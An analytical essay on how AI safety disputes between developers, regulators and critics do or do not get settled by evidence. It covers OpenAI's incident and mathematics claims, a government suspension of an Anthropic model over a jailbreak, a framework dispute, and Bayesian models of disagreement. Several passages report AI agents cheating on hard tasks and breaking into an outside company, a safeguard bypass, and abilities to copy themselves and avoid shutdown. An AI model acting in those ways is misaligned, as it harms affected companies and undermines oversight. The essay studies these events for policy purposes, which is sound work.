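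The independent reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it wasn't part of their job. One section of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is one of the most reassuring statements in the document, but it is a self-report. A reader who sees the two reports come out on the same day could easily assume that the independent one confirms OpenAI's.

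OpenAI's own admissions are more persuasive. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. This does not settle whether OpenAI was careless to miss them, and nobody had asked the outsiders to judge that.

Official inquiries continued after the reports. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, which it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Neither had much reason to stop, because a legislator or an enforcement agency will probably want to know whether the company took reasonable care and whether its fixes work, and the outsiders' agreement with OpenAI excluded evidence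 on both questions.

### OpenAI's mathematics

Mathematics should be the easiest case, because machines can check proofs. OpenAI published its mathematical results in several forms during 2026, so they can be compared.

In February, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such answers are correct without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with machine-checked proofs in a language called Lean. These largely removed the doubt about correctness, but they didn't show how good the model was. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each result, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If it had tried a thousand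 problems to get its ten results, each result would have cost about $200,000.

The biggest claim came on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and it also released a Lean version of the proof. The proof covers a fluid that a smooth outside force acts on. That is enough to solve the problem as officially stated, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, but it leaves open whether a flow can break down without such a force.

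The Lean proof gave mathematicians a good reason to take the result seriously before anyone had worked through it. According to TVP World, the institute still requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it will consider awarding the prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim.

Then in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the computer checked a different argument from the one in the paper, and referees still have to check the paper in the ordinary way.

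A checked proof also can't reveal who did the work, but OpenAI's description of the project shows a good deal of human steering:

- Staff chose the problems and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to separate groups of agents.
- When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution.
- Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that found the proof had this kind of help.

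About 10,000 agents worked at once in that group, and the proof took 88 hours. The model clearly did mathematics that no person at OpenAI had done. Finding out how far it would have got from the problem statement alone would require the full record of prompts and a repeat run without the hints.

The origin of the ideas is more contentious. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. The two had solved a related problem about fluids under an outside force, partly using OpenAI's products. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first. It says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It considers this unlikely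 and points out that the proofs differ significantly.

*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) described this difficulty before any of these announcements. Nobody can confirm that a model's discovery is new without searching its training data, or tell how much a person contributed without the transcripts. Mossel proposes publishing the training data, the training method, the model and every exchange with it, which few companies would agree to do. An auditor with confidential access to OpenAI's training data could instead look for Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, although a search might miss ideas expressed in different words.

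OpenAI's next release addressed some of the complaints. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing it used and the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000. That is roughly one group of results for every eleven problems, though some groups contain progress rather than a solution. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all of them reportedly came from a single agent answering a single prompt, which left much less room for human steering than in the Navier–Stokes project.

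Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs. Somebody has to read the others in full, and with hundreds of papers arriving at once that could take years.

On 26 October OpenAI went back to asking for trust. It said that its model had proved part of another Clay problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee sensibly wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until it is released, outsiders can no more check the claim than they could check a rating of "low risk".

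### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government had the power to stop the sale of an AI model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with a version for trusted partners only, Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, and that testers had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak.

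Three days later, the government used export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the government's use of export controls against AI.

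Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence". Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. It said the method was narrow, had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and gave no abilities that other public models lacked.

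These positions were compatible. Anthropic had said at the launch that no safeguard was perfect, and a narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict a claim that nobody has found a universal one. The two sides disagreed about whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall.

The evidence behind the order turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing it with Amazon and the government, then published its findings in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned. But every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

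If that is right, it strongly counters the claim that the bypass exposed a uniquely dangerous skill. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but this is Anthropic's summary of its opinion. A CAISI report describing the tests it ran and what got through would be much better evidence.

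The government lifted the controls on 30 June. How much the evidence contributed is unclear, because Anthropic made concessions at the same time. It trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement after weeks of negotiation.

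This looks more like the bargaining in the worked example than like a regulator changing its mind. Without a deal, the models stayed off, so Anthropic lost customers each day and had good reason to offer more than the evidence alone required. Two weeks of testing may still have made a deal easier by showing the government that it would give up little by accepting one.

Anthropic said that the industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. If Anthropic's comparison holds up, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Without a standard fixed in advance, the same report could justify either a recall or a routine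 repair. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law, which lifting the order did not create.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

A quieter dispute in February 2026 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, which California's SB 53 had just made legally binding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against behaviour such as deception or sabotage for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

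Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's defence that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card released with the model. It also said, citing proxy tests and its internal experts, that the model hadn't shown such autonomy.

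The two sides disagree about what the framework requires and about the model's autonomy, and better testing could help only with the second question. On the Midas Project's reading, the "high" rating alone triggered the duty, while on OpenAI's reading the duty depends on the model's autonomy. Both sides are reading the same public document, which Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said didn't look ambiguous to him. A court or the Attorney General could settle which reading is correct.

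The evidence on autonomy was weak on both sides. OpenAI relied on its own proxies and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the trait. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped public benchmarks for working independently. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but topping a benchmark doesn't show that a model crosses OpenAI's threshold. The result could therefore depend on who has the burden of proof, because OpenAI and a prosecutor would each struggle to prove their case.

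OpenAI could probably have avoided the argument by rewriting the framework before the release instead of explaining it in the system card. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The five disputes compared

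| Claim | Who doubted it | Outside evidence | What was then agreed | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is a leap in cyber skills | AISLE, curl's lead maintainer, other critics | AISI's simulated attacks, Epoch AI's index | It is much better at exploiting known flaws | Whether it is much better at finding flaws, and how it fares against good defences |
| OpenAI: its account of the Hugging Face attack | Journalists and officials with further questions | METR and Redwood's report on the agents' behaviour | Which models took part, and that hard or impossible tasks encouraged cheating | Whether OpenAI was careless, and whether its safeguards and fixes work |
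| OpenAI: its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Mathematicians | A public Lean proof, Hansen's comparison with the paper | The Lean proof is probably a valid solution | Whether the paper is correct, how much people helped and whether user data played a part |
| Anthropic: Fable 5's safeguards are strong, and the bypass was minor | The US government | Amazon's report, CAISI's tests as Anthropic describes them | The models could return with a new filter | How serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall |
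| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need extra safeguards | The Midas Project, Encode's Nathan Calvin | Neither side cited an independent test of its autonomy | The model's cyber risk is "high" | What the framework required, and how autonomous the model is |

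## Which disagreements survive evidence that both sides accept?

People on both sides of the argument over Mythos cited the same AISI results and still disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Such disagreements can persist because the two sides started with different beliefs about the danger, disagree about what the test implies for the world outside it, or would accept different amounts of risk. Another test may help a lot with one of these disagreements but not at all with another.

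### Different starting beliefs

Suppose the developer in the running example thinks there is a 1% chance that its model could carry a novice through a serious cyberattack, while the regulator thinks the chance is 50%. An independent evaluator then gets an alarming result. Both sides accept it, and both agree that it is ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't. Each side multiplies its odds by ten:

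$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=10\times\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Both sides' odds rise tenfold, which takes the developer's probability from 1% to 9% and the regulator's from 50% to 91%.

| Alarming results, each independent | Developer | Regulator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 49 points |
| One | 9% | 91% | 82 points |
| Two | 50% | 99% | 49 points |
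| Three | 91% | 99.9% | 9 points |

The first result widens the gap, although both sides raise their estimates and neither makes a mistake. The developer's estimate rises ninefold, yet an onlooker might well accuse the developer of ignoring the evidence. A reassuring result of the same strength would have narrowed the gap at once, lowering the developer's estimate to 0.1% and the regulator's to 9%.

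The second and third rows of results assume that the tests are independent, which repeated tests of the same kind usually aren't. Suppose a dangerous model always triggers the alarm, a safe one triggers it 10% of the time, and half of those false alarms come from a fault in the test that would affect every later run. Two alarms are then 19 times more likely from a dangerous model than from a safe one, instead of 100 times, and further runs can't raise that above 20. The developer's estimate of the probability of danger would therefore never pass 17%. A test by a different team using a different method would probably persuade the developer more than another run of the same test.

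### Should honest people end up agreeing?

A theorem seems to imply that such disagreements shouldn't last. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

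The proof starts from all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's probability, $q_1$, must be the same in each of these situations, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's overall probability across all of them is therefore also $q_1$. The same reasoning about the second person gives $q_2$. Both figures are for the same event in the same situations, and the two people started with the same probabilities, so $q_1=q_2$.

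Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias nobody knows. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each may have tossed the coin several times, they can't work this out from one figure, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. They have to keep exchanging revised figures until they agree, though showing each other the tosses would be quicker.

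In a passage reproduced on Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that a person's opinion can be a powerful summary of everything that person knows. This works only if the opinion is honest. As in the cheap-talk model, a developer that wants to release a system would report a low probability of danger whatever it knew, so the regulator can't treat the developer's 1% estimate as a summary of its private tests. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that obstacles to sharing data can keep even honest estimates from becoming common knowledge, and that it is problematic to assume people start with identical beliefs.

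Aumann also had doubts, noting that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. In the dispute between the developer and the regulator, the estimates of 1% and 50% already violate the theorem's first condition, unless the difference comes entirely from evidence the two sides haven't yet shared.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

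People may disagree about AI risk because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This only weakly supports the idea, because people who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested it more directly in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction, and 11 people worried about AI, who were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field well. Over eight weeks, participants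 read, made forecasts, argued online and summarised each other's views on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change was due to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk.

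Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also disagreed about timing. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the date when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median worried participant gave 2045. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

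This study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often people in general change their minds. But stubbornness isn't unique to arguments about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

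### Which evidence would have moved them?

Participants also forecast events that might happen by the end of 2030 and estimated how each would change their view of the risk. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar independent evaluator, would conclude that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every worried participant, and this question had the largest expected reduction in disagreement for 49 of the 121 pairs.

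If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, about the same tenfold change as in the Bayes example. If it didn't, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. In a typical pair, with estimates 23 points apart, a positive finding would widen the gap to 30 points and a negative one would narrow it to 19. On average, learning the answer would remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

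The expected effect is small partly because sceptics thought a positive finding had only a 1% chance. Anyone with an estimate of 0.1% also has to expect small changes, because if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their estimate should already have been higher than 0.1%.

Each group would also have learned most from people like themselves. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. An important discovery by an evaluator whom only one side respects could therefore leave the other side's opinion unchanged.

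The participants made these forecasts in spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and may think differently now. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can break into an outside company, but that alone wouldn't answer the METR question, which requires evidence of all three abilities.

### Different views of what a result means

Worried participants disagreed among themselves about what a positive finding from METR would mean. Some would have become more worried, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner than they expected. Others would have become less worried, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time for governments to respond. These reactions roughly cancelled out, and the group's median stayed at 25%. One sceptic doubted that the finding would mean much, since models might have the three abilities only in a very weak form.

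Even unlimited data may not settle this kind of disagreement. Economists had shown that people will eventually agree if they see enough signals and know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that a tiny amount of uncertainty about those probabilities can leave substantial disagreement even after infinitely many signals.

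Suppose a developer and a regulator both think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. Both expect a test to flag a dangerous model in about 70% of runs and a safe one in about 30%. After a million runs, the test has flagged the model in 50% of them, which neither expected. The regulator thinks a dangerous model that sometimes hides its skill is ten times likelier to produce that rate than a safe model with a faulty test, and the developer thinks the reverse. The regulator now puts the chance of danger at 91% and the developer at 9%, although they started with the same belief and saw the same results. Another million runs wouldn't settle the disagreement, so they would have to investigate the test itself, perhaps by reading transcripts of the runs or by trying it on models they already know to be safe.

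More often, the two sides agree about what happened in a test but not about whether it would happen elsewhere. A model that breaks into a simulated network with no defenders might or might not be able to break into a real bank. Asking whether a model is safe in a particular setting, rather than in general, can narrow this disagreement.

### Permission for one use at a time

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission should apply to a specific use of a model, not to the model as a whole. Its main reason is that a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' productivity and quality on many tasks. On one complex management problem, however, AI made correct answers 19 percentage points less likely, a failure that a good average score would have hidden.

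They compare this to licensing a surgeon. Nobody needs a theory of how her brain works, but she has to show competence in a defined role, and the authorities can withdraw her licence. For AI, they would require six things for each use:

- a defined area of use;
- an independent way to check the results;
- monitoring after release;
- a named party who is responsible;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
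- conditions for withdrawing permission.

Under one rule for granting permission, each requirement counts as either present or absent, and a single absence is enough to withhold permission. In one review, only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US had documents that included a prospective study for monitoring the device after it went on sale. The other 630 would fail the rule on monitoring, however well they did in trials.

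The approach could shrink a dispute considerably. A developer and a regulator who can't agree that a coding model is safe might still agree to let a bank's engineers use it on the bank's own systems, with logging. They could then test it in that setting and argue only about wider access. But the idea suits hospitals and lenders better than the running example, because a novice planning a cyberattack won't ask for approval. Konrad and colleagues answer a similar objection, about freely downloadable models, by saying that the duties pass to whoever builds the model into an important process. That gives regulators somebody to hold responsible for a bad medical tool but does little to stop criminals.

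Even when a use meets all six conditions, Konrad and colleagues say only that an institution may consider allowing it. They leave the institution to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Suppose further tests lead the developer and the regulator to agree that releasing the model has a 1% chance of leading to a serious attack. They may still disagree about whether to release it. In the cheap-talk example, a regulator that thought the harm would be four times the benefit had to be 80% sure that a model was safe. By the same rule, a developer that thinks the harm would be 50 times the benefit will accept up to about a 2% chance of an attack, while a regulator that thinks the harm would be 200 times the benefit will accept only up to 0.5%. At 1%, the developer wants to release the model and the regulator wants to stop it, though neither has misread the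 evidence.

New evidence can still end this argument without changing anyone's values. If a reassuring result were slightly more than twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, it would bring the probability below 0.5%, and both sides would allow the release. An alarming result of about the same strength would raise it to 2%, and both would refuse. Their different limits matter only while the probability lies between them. But if one side thinks the harm would be a million times the benefit, its limit is about one in a million, and no realistic amount of testing could support a figure that low.

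An apparent disagreement over values may also come from different incentives or a factual dispute. Suppose both sides agree that the harm would be 200 times the benefit, but the developer would receive the whole benefit and pay for only a quarter of the harm. It would then behave as if the harm were 50 times the benefit. If it were liable for all the harm, its limit would match the regulator's. The developer might also argue that a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, so its own release would add little harm. That is a factual claim, which the regulator could try to check.

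People can also agree about what to do while disagreeing widely about the probability of catastrophe. One of the sceptics in the institute's study thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". If a government would accept no more than a 0.05% risk of existential catastrophe, both the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% would justify action.

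Differences in values may explain less of the public argument over AI than one might expect. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent supporters and critics of AI said about extinction, jobs and human relationships on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morality. But officials, unlike podcast guests, have to approve or refuse releases. A burden of proof only determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so someone must still decide what level of risk the evidence has to rule out.

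### Stating the disagreement before the test

Ezra Karger, who helped run the institute's study, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it is very hard to find people in policy debates who state the belief they are starting from. A regulator could ask each side for that belief before commissioning another test. Each side would write down how likely it thinks the danger is, how each possible result would change that estimate, and the highest probability at which it would allow the release. If no result would change the developer's mind, the regulator would know that before paying for the test.

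Asking can also show that a popular topic doesn't matter to either side. In the institute's study, neither group's median participant would have changed their estimate after learning whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment.
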